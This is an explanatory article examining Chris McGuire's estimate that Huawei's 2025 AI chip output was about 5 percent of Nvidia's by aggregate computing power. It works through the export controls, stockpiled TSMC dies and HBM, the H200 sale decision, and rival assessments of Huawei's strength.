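# Chris McGuire's estimate of Huawei's AI chip output compared with Nvidia's

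## AI chips, US export controls and the H200 decision

Nvidia is the leading US designer of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese one. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, is Huawei's main domestic supplier. Since October 2022 the US government has barred sales of the most capable AI chips to China. It also restricts sales of the machines that Chinese factories would need to make equally good ones. Much of the dispute over how well these controls work is about how much computing power Huawei can produce.

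In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published on 15 December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, put Huawei's AI chip output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's for 2025 and expected the share to shrink, even on assumptions generous to Huawei. He measured output by aggregate computing power, which is the number of chips a company makes multiplied by the performance of each. He concluded that the US export controls should stay.

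### What an AI chip consists of

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, points out that people use "chip" to mean either a single piece of processed silicon or the complete device that goes into a server. It is clearer to call the single piece a "die" and the complete device a "chip" or "unit".

An AI chip's compute die does the arithmetic. Manufacturers can't make a die larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several side by side in one package. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two compute dies of roughly 665 square millimetres each. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also join two compute dies.

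A compute die sits idle whenever data fails to reach it in time. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking layers of ordinary memory. The stacks (eight in a Blackwell chip) are placed right beside the compute dies on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The interposer has thousands of very short connections, far more than a circuit board could offer. Assembling these parts, called packaging, is itself a difficult manufacturing step, and a failure can waste good dies and memory.

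Each 910C uses two dies, so a million good dies can make at most 500,000 chips, and none without memory. Press reports often confuse the number of dies with the number of chips. For example, the two million "chips" in the Tom's Hardware headline *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* were dies. Huawei could use them to make up to two million of the older Ascend 910B, which uses one die, but only one million 910Cs.

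### How regulators measure performance

The performance half of the calculation rests on a measure from US export law, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), defined it as follows. (The bureau, BIS for short, is the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

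MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist largely of this operation. The industry counts each step as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The product of the first two terms usually matches the operations-per-second figure on a datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

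Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs half as many operations per second, and its TPP is the same. TPP includes the bit length so that chips using different number formats can be compared on one scale.

To calculate TPP, BIS takes the highest theoretical peak the manufacturer claims, summed over all the processing units on the chip. It counts only "dense" calculations, not "sparse" ones, in which the hardware skips some of the zeros and for which Nvidia advertises a figure twice as high. The 2023 rule controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is equivalent to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with a high performance density,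 which is TPP divided by die area.

A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by the H100's TPP. By McGuire's figures, the 910C has about 80 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, so a million 910Cs equal about 800,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI cautions that this on-paper comparison leaves out memory, networking and software, all of which affect a chip's performance in use. For example, the H200 gets the same score as the H100 even though it moves data in and out of memory faster. McGuire notes that this speed, called memory bandwidth, often matters more than TPP for inference, the running of finished AI models.

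### The controls that bind Huawei

Huawei once had the same access to chip manufacturing as its best American rivals. In late 2018, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, and TSMC made the processors for both. The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology. A lower number means that transistors are packed more densely, so a chip of the same size can do more computing.

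The first Trump administration ended this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that the administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods. In 2020 it also claimed jurisdiction over any company in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. That rule stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, and production of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a forerunner of the 910C, ended the same year. The administration also put SMIC, the obvious replacement for TSMC, on the Entity List.

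In October 2022 the Biden administration extended its export controls from individual companies to all of China, barring it from buying AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, or better. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the link between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with the rule. A year later BIS closed that loophole by basing the limits on TPP and performance density, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to meet them.

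Those rules constrained Nvidia's Chinese customers, while the accompanying limits on chipmaking equipment constrained Huawei. According to American Affairs, the October 2022 rules required licences for tools, and for the work of US persons, at Chinese plants making processors at 16/14 nanometres. American toolmakers had to pull their US staff out of SMIC. Japan and the Netherlands, home to other essential suppliers, did not agree to the rules at first, but both later aligned their own controls with Washington's. The most consequential measure is the Dutch block on exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judges that this should in principle put 2- and 3-nanometre chips out of China's reach.

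SMIC uses the previous generation of lithography machines. It makes finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs and the risk of defects. McGuire describes the company as stuck at 7 nanometres, the process Nvidia last used for the A100. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips has a density of about 224 million.

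The equipment controls have limited how good SMIC's dies can be more firmly than how many it can make. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that some ASML machines capable of 7-nanometre work could still go to China, even to certain SMIC sites. Japan and the Netherlands also tended to follow American restrictions months late, if at all, and Chinese firms used the delay to order years' worth of tools.

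CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that Chinese firms could keep buying high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in bulk because earlier controls concentrated on processors. The US government stopped this on 2 December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on US-origin HBM and much foreign-made HBM, along with new limits on 24 types of chipmaking equipment. The HBM controls apply to memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2024). CSIS named Huawei's 910B and 910C among the main targets. Companies had until 31 December to comply with some of the controls.

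### Two foreign stockpiles

US export controls formally cut off Huawei's access to TSMC after 2020 and to advanced foreign HBM after 2024, but its output in 2024 and 2025 still relied on large stocks of TSMC-made dies and foreign HBM.

The dies came from TSMC through an intermediary. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them, found that a die in the Ascend 910B was made by TSMC, not by SMIC as earlier reports had said. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a closely similar design. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business relationship with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

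US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, while Patel and colleagues estimated more than 2.9 million, the figure closest to the one McGuire uses. At two dies per chip, 2.9 million would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, though any dies Huawei had already used in 910Bs would reduce that number.

Chinese firms acquired most of the memory openly, before the ban took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks, of which Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. They estimate that the total is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which implies about eight stacks per chip. Epoch AI's estimate is less precise but consistent with this, at more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Some HBM still reached China in 2025 inside non-functional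 chips that served only to carry the memory, but Patel and colleagues believe this route has since closed.

Physical evidence supports the general picture. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights opened several 910C samples and found TSMC dies and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. A few samples cannot establish what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts, and McGuire treats it as unknown how many Ascend chips China both fabricated and packaged itself.

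This matters for forecasts because Huawei's shipments in those two years reflect what it had bought as well as what Chinese factories could make. Of the two stocks, memory looked harder to replace. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have ample capacity for dies by the end of 2025, but Chinese HBM production had barely begun. They also noted that Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM in trade talks with Washington, but not for renewed access to TSMC or to lithography machines. In Epoch AI's model, the foreign memory runs out in 2026.

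### McGuire and the H200 approval

McGuire helped make the policy he was assessing. According to his Council on Foreign Relations page, *Chris McGuire*, he was a career official for more than a decade and served as deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024. There he "crafted and implemented" the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls, among other measures. He therefore knows the rules first-hand and has an interest in their success. Readers can check much of his estimate, however, because he built it largely from the two companies' published roadmaps and from production figures already in circulation.

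The second Trump administration had begun to relax those rules before McGuire wrote. In the spring of 2025 it required Nvidia to obtain a licence to sell even the H20 to China, but by August it had approved the sales on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. Chinese authorities then raised security concerns about the chip.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced a much larger concession on Truth Social. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. The same approach was to apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. By McGuire's comparison, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, though Nvidia's most advanced chips, which are better still, remained off limits. Until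 then BIS had reviewed applications to export the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban.

The government collects the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for a security review, before they go on to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026. A day later, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, and required a qualified third-party laboratory in the United States to test them. Federal law forbids fees in connection with export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the Congressional Research Service considers the arrangement's legality debatable.

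Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) explained that the White House approved the H200 partly to challenge Huawei in its home market. McGuire's article, which appeared a week after the announcement and opens with the H200 decision, disputes the underlying premise that Huawei is strong enough to need challenging. He argues that if Huawei can supply only a small part of what Chinese AI companies want, American chips would mostly add to China's computing power instead of displacing Huawei's chips.

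## McGuire's case: a small and shrinking share

To assess Huawei as a rival to Nvidia, McGuire divides Huawei's aggregate computing power, measured in TPP, by Nvidia's for each year from 2025 to 2027. He takes the performance figures from the two companies' product plans. Chip counts are much less certain, so he uses two sets for Huawei.

### Performance per chip

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the company's plans on 18 March 2025, and Huawei published a three-year plan on 18 September. McGuire compared each company's best chip and found that Nvidia's had about five times the TPP of Huawei's Ascend 910C at the end of 2025. He expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027.

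Nvidia's progress accounts for most of that widening, but both versions of the Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, also have a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei does not plan to pass Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 arrives in the last quarter of 2027. McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips, and that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips.

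The 950's design gives some support to the first suggestion. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cut the size of each compute die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. But the step backwards is somewhat smaller than the TPP figures imply. The 950 can work directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, at 1,000 trillion operations per second, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*. The 910C has no such mode. Its 16-bit floating-point speed is 800 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Some models could therefore run faster on the 950.

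McGuire had projected a larger gap in the autumn of 2025, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He put it at about four times, growing to 26 times by the third quarter of 2027. He does not explain why 26 became 17. A likely reason is that Nvidia advertises more than one speed for the same chip. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Glenn K. Lockwood lists a headline speed of 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers and 35 petaflops for ordinary matrix arithmetic. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The first speed is 1.4 times the second, close to the ratio of about 1.5 between McGuire's two estimates. Epoch AI later calculated a gap of 17.5 times for 2027, so 17 looks like the better estimate.

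### Numbers of chips

Huang had said that Nvidia would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, double its 2024 output. McGuire uses 4.5 million for 2025 and assumes that output grows 50 percent in each of the next two years, a cautious rate after a year of doubling. He also assumes that each new Nvidia chip makes up 20 percent of the company's output in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

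For Huawei, the median case is 400,000 chips in 2025, all of them 910Cs. It rises to 1 million in 2026, half 910Cs and half 950s, and to 2 million in 2027, all 950s. The high case has twice as many chips as the median case in each year, in the same mix.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.125 million |
| Huawei median case, chips | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
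| Share of Nvidia's computing power | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei high case, chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Share of Nvidia's computing power | 5% | 4% | 2% |

All the shares are McGuire's except the 2026 median, which is half the high share for that year. The Wire China gives his 2025 high figure more precisely, as 5.3 percent.

### The 2026 share, worked through

Published chip specifications are enough to reconstruct the 4 percent for 2026. The 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 800 × 16, or 12,800. The 950's is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. On Nvidia's side, the B300, the best Blackwell chip, performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 60,000. Rubin performs 35,000 trillion, for a TPP of 140,000. In the high case:

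Huawei's total = (1 million × 12,800) + (1 million × 8,000) = 20.8 billion

Nvidia's average TPP = (0.8 × 60,000) + (0.2 × 140,000) = 76,000

Nvidia's total = 6.75 million × 76,000 = 513 billion

Huawei's share = 20.8 ÷ 513 = 4.1 percent

These inputs also roughly match McGuire's statement that 3 million H200s would be about 9 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026; they give 9.3 percent. The fit is looser for 2027. If Rubin's successor has twice Rubin's TPP, or 280,000, which is roughly what a seventeenfold gap implies, Huawei's high-case share is 1.9 percent, in line with McGuire's 2 percent. But 4.5 million H200s would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's 2027 total, while McGuire puts them at 3 percent.

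The reconstruction also shows why Huawei's share falls while its output rises. In the high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but the switch to the 950 cuts TPP per chip by more than a third, so its total computing power only triples. Nvidia makes just over twice as many chips, but their average TPP roughly quadruples, so its total computing power grows almost ninefold.

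Changing one input at a time shows how much the 2026 result depends on each:

| Change to the 2026 high case | Huawei's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.1% |
| Huawei makes 1 million chips (the median case) | 2.0% |
| Rubin counts at its headline 50 petaflops | 3.5% |
| Nvidia ships no Rubin chips in 2026 | 5.1% |
| Nvidia's chips count at their 8-bit speeds | 5.3% |
| Nvidia's output stays at 4.5 million chips | 6.1% |
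| Huawei makes 5 million 910Cs | 12.5% |

The number of Huawei chips matters most, partly because it has the widest range of plausible values. The 5 million in the last row is roughly how many chips Patel and colleagues thought Chinese factories could supply dies for in 2026 if HBM were no obstacle, but they did not expect Huawei to get that memory.

The 8-bit row needs explaining because the B300's TPP depends on the number format. On most chips, halving the bits doubles the speed, so the TPP is the same in either format. But the B300 runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, so its TPP is 60,000 in 4-bit and 40,000 in 8-bit. McGuire evidently used the larger figure, since 60,000 is 4.7 times the 910C's TPP and 40,000 is only 3.1 times. The export rule calls for the highest value, but Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites industry experts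 who said that AI companies were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed to train models. The choice hardly matters for Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster touting 1 FP4 ZettaFLOPS performance* gives 8-bit and 4-bit speeds for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, and the 8-bit speed works out to a TPP of about 133,000 per chip.

If customers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, TPP would understate Nvidia's lead, because it counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the chip sales, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 measured by 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much measured by 4-bit speed.

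McGuire's 20/80 rule probably overstates Huawei's share. Epoch AI estimates that the B300, which came out in mid-2025, made up perhaps half of Nvidia's Blackwell sales at first and two-thirds a quarter later. If Rubin made up 40 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 instead of 20 percent, Huawei's share would drop to 3.3 percent.

### What analysts expected Huawei to make

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department gave the lowest of the prominent estimates. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the department's export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. McGuire cites this estimate along with reports from people familiar with Huawei's plans, who gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000. He also cites SemiAnalysis's estimate of up to 1.5 million dies but only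 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the memory shortage. On this basis he describes the 800,000 chips in the high case as double the highest public estimates.

Two other estimates for 2025 were well above 200,000 chips. In May, Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, forecast that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips of all types, as reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In September, Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, put 2025 output at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

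McGuire may have taken his SemiAnalysis numbers from another of the firm's publications, but more likely he mixed up two years. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, a total close to his 1.5 million. Their forecast that Chinese memory would suffice for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs was for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's AI chip capabilities still pale in comparison to American silicon* repeated the lower figure as SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025.

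The mistake makes the 2025 high case much less generous than McGuire suggests, but it leaves the share almost unchanged. SemiAnalysis's own mix of chips, counting a 910B as half a 910C, comes to just under 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. In a report obtained by The Wire China, Nvidia privately gave the US government a higher number, saying that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. If all of them had been 910Cs, the share would have been about 6.6 percent.

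The high case for 2026 was 2 million chips, far above the estimates McGuire had to work with. SemiAnalysis estimated 300,000 or fewer. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, said Huawei was planning 600,000 910Cs. They also spoke of up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips at two dies each.

Other analysts' estimates suggested a similar share. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, which ranged from 1 to 4 percent of American production, with SemiAnalysis's the highest. For 2026 the range was 1 to 2 percent. These percentages are somewhat lower than they would be in a comparison with Nvidia alone, because they are shares of all US AI chip production.

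McGuire had been more sceptical of Huawei a few months earlier. In the ChinaTalk interview he accepted that the numbers were uncertain but leaned towards the Commerce Department's 200,000, saying the government probably had good reason for publishing it. He read the Bloomberg report as support, since a doubling to 600,000 implied about 300,000 in 2025. His article therefore credits Huawei with more chips than he seems to have thought likely.

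In the interview, McGuire also calculated that if Nvidia made seven to eight million chips in 2027, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's best, Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match it. He assumed that 30 percent of SMIC's dies would work, that 75 percent would survive packaging and that half of SMIC's advanced capacity would go to Ascend chips. Huawei would then need 11 million wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies. TSMC's entire annual output is about 17 million. The later article uses a smaller performance gap but more Nvidia chips, and its inputs give a similar total of roughly 210 million Ascend 950s.

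### The caveats

In an appendix McGuire lists several things that he left out, and he expects that including them would make the American lead look larger.

One caveat is that the comparison leaves out other chip companies. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in the following year, which would add 12 percent to Huawei's high-case total for 2025. McGuire estimates that Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's total, so including other companies clearly favours his conclusion.

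McGuire is also sure that the uncertainty over Huawei's output is mostly on the downside, because its newer chips have a lower TPP and production problems could keep it below even the median case. This is harder to accept, because if memory was the constraint, as Patel and colleagues thought, any new source of it, including smuggling, could raise output quickly.

McGuire also discusses the difference between advertised and actual performance. His evidence is a finding by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which he reports inconsistently. In the main text he writes that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, and a little later that the H100 is "60 percent better", which is a slightly smaller gap. In the appendix he compares the 910C with the H200 instead. The H100 and H200 could easily perform differently in a practical test because their memory speeds differ. None of this affects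 the shares, which he calculates from advertised TPP alone.

Finally, he writes that TPP leaves out the benefit Nvidia's chips get from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. This is only partly true for the B300, whose TPP of 60,000 is already calculated from its 4-bit speed.

The list does not include memory bandwidth, although McGuire says it often matters more than TPP for running finished models. Huawei does better on that measure. The 910C moves 3.2 terabytes per second and the B300 moves 8, so Nvidia's lead is two and a half times, compared with five times by TPP. Epoch AI gives 1.6 terabytes per second for the 950PR, 4 for the 950DT and 22 for Rubin. With the chip numbers in the 2026 high case, Huawei's total bandwidth would be between 7 and 10 percent of Nvidia's, depending on which 950 it made. That is still small, but about twice the percentage by TPP.

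### Three million H200s

In his policy argument, McGuire applies the same arithmetic to American exports, supposing that Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. Their combined TPP would be about 47 billion. In the high case, that is more than twice what Huawei would make in 2026 and one and a half times what it would make in 2027. He concludes that the sale would give China more computing power than it could produce in any single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Huawei's output keeps doubling after 2027, it would pass 47 billion in 2028 in the high case and in 2029 in the median case, which matches his dates.

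To show what this could mean, McGuire divides the chips equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which would give each company 750,000 in 2026. The largest AI data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000. He also expects that Chinese cloud companies, which had built no known large AI data centres abroad, could begin to compete with American ones in other countries.

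The 3 million figure is an assumption about sales, which depend on Beijing allowing the chips into China. Beijing had already rejected the weaker H20, though McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's doesn't by itself show how much of China's demand Huawei could meet, because Nvidia supplies most of the world. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese customers wanted a similar fraction of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, Huawei's high-case output, at 4 percent of Nvidia's, would cover at most about a fifth of that demand. A shortfall that large supports McGuire's view that H200s would mostly add to China's supply.

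H200 sales to China could also reduce supply elsewhere. The Institute for Progress pointed out that H200s and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, manufacturing and packaging capacity. If that capacity ran short, Nvidia could fill Chinese orders only by making fewer Blackwell chips for American and allied customers.

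## The case that Huawei is a serious competitor

The Trump administration approved H200 exports based on an assessment of Huawei's strength almost opposite to McGuire's. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that US officials concluded Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. The officials also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of these chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

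On this view, keeping Nvidia out of China would mainly leave the market to Huawei, and China would not be short of computing power for long. The officials considered everything from exporting no AI chips to sending enough of them to "overwhelm" Huawei, and settled on selling the H200 but not Blackwell chips. One likely aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI models on Nvidia chips. Developers who switch to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, have to rework their code, and the more of them stay with Nvidia, the fewer there are to find and fix CANN's faults.

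Most people who consider Huawei a serious competitor made their case before McGuire's article appeared, and none of those discussed here answers him by name. The closest to a reply is a Tom's Hardware news report on the article, which accepted his findings but suggested that they weaken the rationale for export controls, presumably because there is less need to restrain a rival that can't catch up. McGuire's answer to that argument, in The Wire China, is that Nvidia is ahead largely because the controls on chipmaking equipment have held Huawei back.

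### "A few million" chips

Three million 910Cs would have about 7.5 percent of the computing power that McGuire's assumptions imply for Nvidia in 2026, nearly twice the share in his high case.

The head of Hydra Host, an AI data centre company, went further in RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*. Citing "industry forecasts", he expected Huawei to ship more than 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and make 5 million 910C-class chips in 2026. Both numbers match SemiAnalysis's September 2025 work, but 5 million was its hypothetical figure if there were no shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its forecast was 300,000 or fewer.

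The dispute over Huawei's output is mostly about how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can get. The RealClearMarkets article assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had stockpiled enough older Japanese tools to produce HBM in time for Huawei's next chips. The White House figure depends on a similar assumption or on a large supply of smuggled memory. On 12 December 2025 the chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a House panel on China, asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on the evidence behind the H200 decision.

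### A protected market

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has been the best-known advocate of selling to China. ChinaTalk recounts that in the autumn of 2025 he said China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States and ridiculed the idea that a country so good at manufacturing could not make AI chips. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

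Nvidia made a more detailed case in a 2025 report to the US government, which The Wire China reviewed. Nvidia argued that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", and that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed shut out of China. It expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, with output reaching 50,000 a month. It also expected SMIC to be making several million of the weaker 910B by 2027.

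These numbers came from outside analysts, and Nvidia left out how much less each Huawei chip can do. Nvidia had pointed to a stockpile of 2 to 3 million TSMC-made chips, which were in fact dies. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chips and AI policy, compared that stockpile with American companies' production, which would be equivalent to more than 60 million 910Cs over 2025 and 2026. McGuire thinks US policy encouraged this sort of exaggeration. He told ChinaTalk that once Washington began to allow exports of chips slightly better than China's best, American companies had a reason to overstate how good China's best were.

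The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has a better argument because it doesn't depend on Huawei already being strong. ITIF's *Backfire* claims that cutting Huawei off cost American suppliers more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024 and forced Huawei to develop replacements. The company spent heavily on research, got help from the Chinese government and built its own operating system. Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI chips, arguing that the fewer American chips China can buy, the harder it will work to develop its own.

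ITIF's own figures suggest that the argument is weaker where Huawei needs the most advanced manufacturing. Huawei's share of the world smartphone market fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered only to 4 percent by December 2024. Its share of smartphone processors fell from 16 percent in 2020 to zero, then recovered to 4 percent. Huawei's AI chips are similar in this respect, since they also depended on TSMC.

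ITIF (2025) also supports the allied restrictions on chipmaking machines, especially extreme ultraviolet lithography, as a far better way to slow China than broad bans on selling it chips. McGuire, too, thinks those machines are the part of the supply chain that China will find hardest to replace. They disagree about whether to sell China finished chips.

### Systems instead of single chips

Customers need working systems, and Huawei can build a powerful one from weak chips by using more of them. On paper, the White House officials were right about the CloudMatrix. Its 384 chips have a combined TPP of 384 × 12,800, or 4.9 million. A rack of 72 B300s, Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, has a combined TPP of 72 × 60,000, or 4.3 million.

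The Select Committee on the CCP objected in its letter that Huawei's CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips to get this result. Running them takes more electricity, but the letter quotes SemiAnalysis's view that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints", meaning that chips are the scarce resource.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in the connections between chips. In a CloudMatrix, optical links join 16 racks, and each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to the others without congesting the shared network. An Nvidia chip can send 900 gigabytes per second inside its 72-chip rack but only 100 outside it. A job too large for one Nvidia rack could therefore suit the CloudMatrix better.

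Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPod, is much larger, with 8,192 Ascend 950s. It cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data travelling between distant chips has to share links. Sharing links matters less for "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text, because the messages between chips are very small. Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures outsiders need to judge how well the full system works.

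McGuire does not contest the engineering. He told ChinaTalk that when he analysed Huawei in government, the working assumption was that linking chips together cost nothing in performance. His objection is that Huawei can't build many of these systems. In his article, McGuire puts the high-case totals up to 2027 at under 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPods, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. The division is as follows:

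CloudMatrix systems = (800,000 + 1,000,000) 910Cs ÷ 384 = 4,688

SuperPods = (1,000,000 + 4,000,000) 950s ÷ 8,192 = 610

Nvidia racks = (4.5 + 6.75 + 10.125) million chips ÷ 72 = 296,875

Counting systems this way exaggerates Nvidia's lead. One SuperPod has the TPP of about 15 racks of B300s, so it isn't comparable to a single rack. About a fifth of Nvidia's 2025 chips also belonged to the older Hopper generation, which doesn't go into these racks. It is fairer to convert all of Huawei's chips over the three years into B300 racks by TPP, which gives about 14,600 racks. That is three times the number of CloudMatrix systems but only 5 percent of Nvidia's rack count, and many of Nvidia's racks would hold the stronger Rubin chips.

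Large systems can give a Chinese company a machine as capable as an American one, but they can't raise China's total computing power because their chips would otherwise have been used elsewhere.

### Bandwidth, price and software

Another objection concerns TPP itself. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed more than arithmetic does. A buyer also cares about how much performance a given sum of money will buy. Epoch AI compared the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, with Nvidia's B300 on both counts:

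| | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 2 times |
| Price | $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 | |
| Arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 teraflops | 0.34 teraflops | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes per second | 0.2 gigabytes per second | none |

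(Epoch AI's speed for the B300 is a little below the 15 petaflops behind the TPP of 60,000.)

Huawei matches Nvidia on the last measure, but the tie depends on a price that Epoch AI assumed because there was no official one. At $25,000, Nvidia would be 25 percent ahead. The 950DT is also the version that needs scarce HBM. The 950PR, which Huawei could produce earlier and in larger numbers, uses a more plentiful kind of memory with less than half the bandwidth. A good price makes a chip more attractive to buyers, but Huawei is limited by how many chips it can supply.

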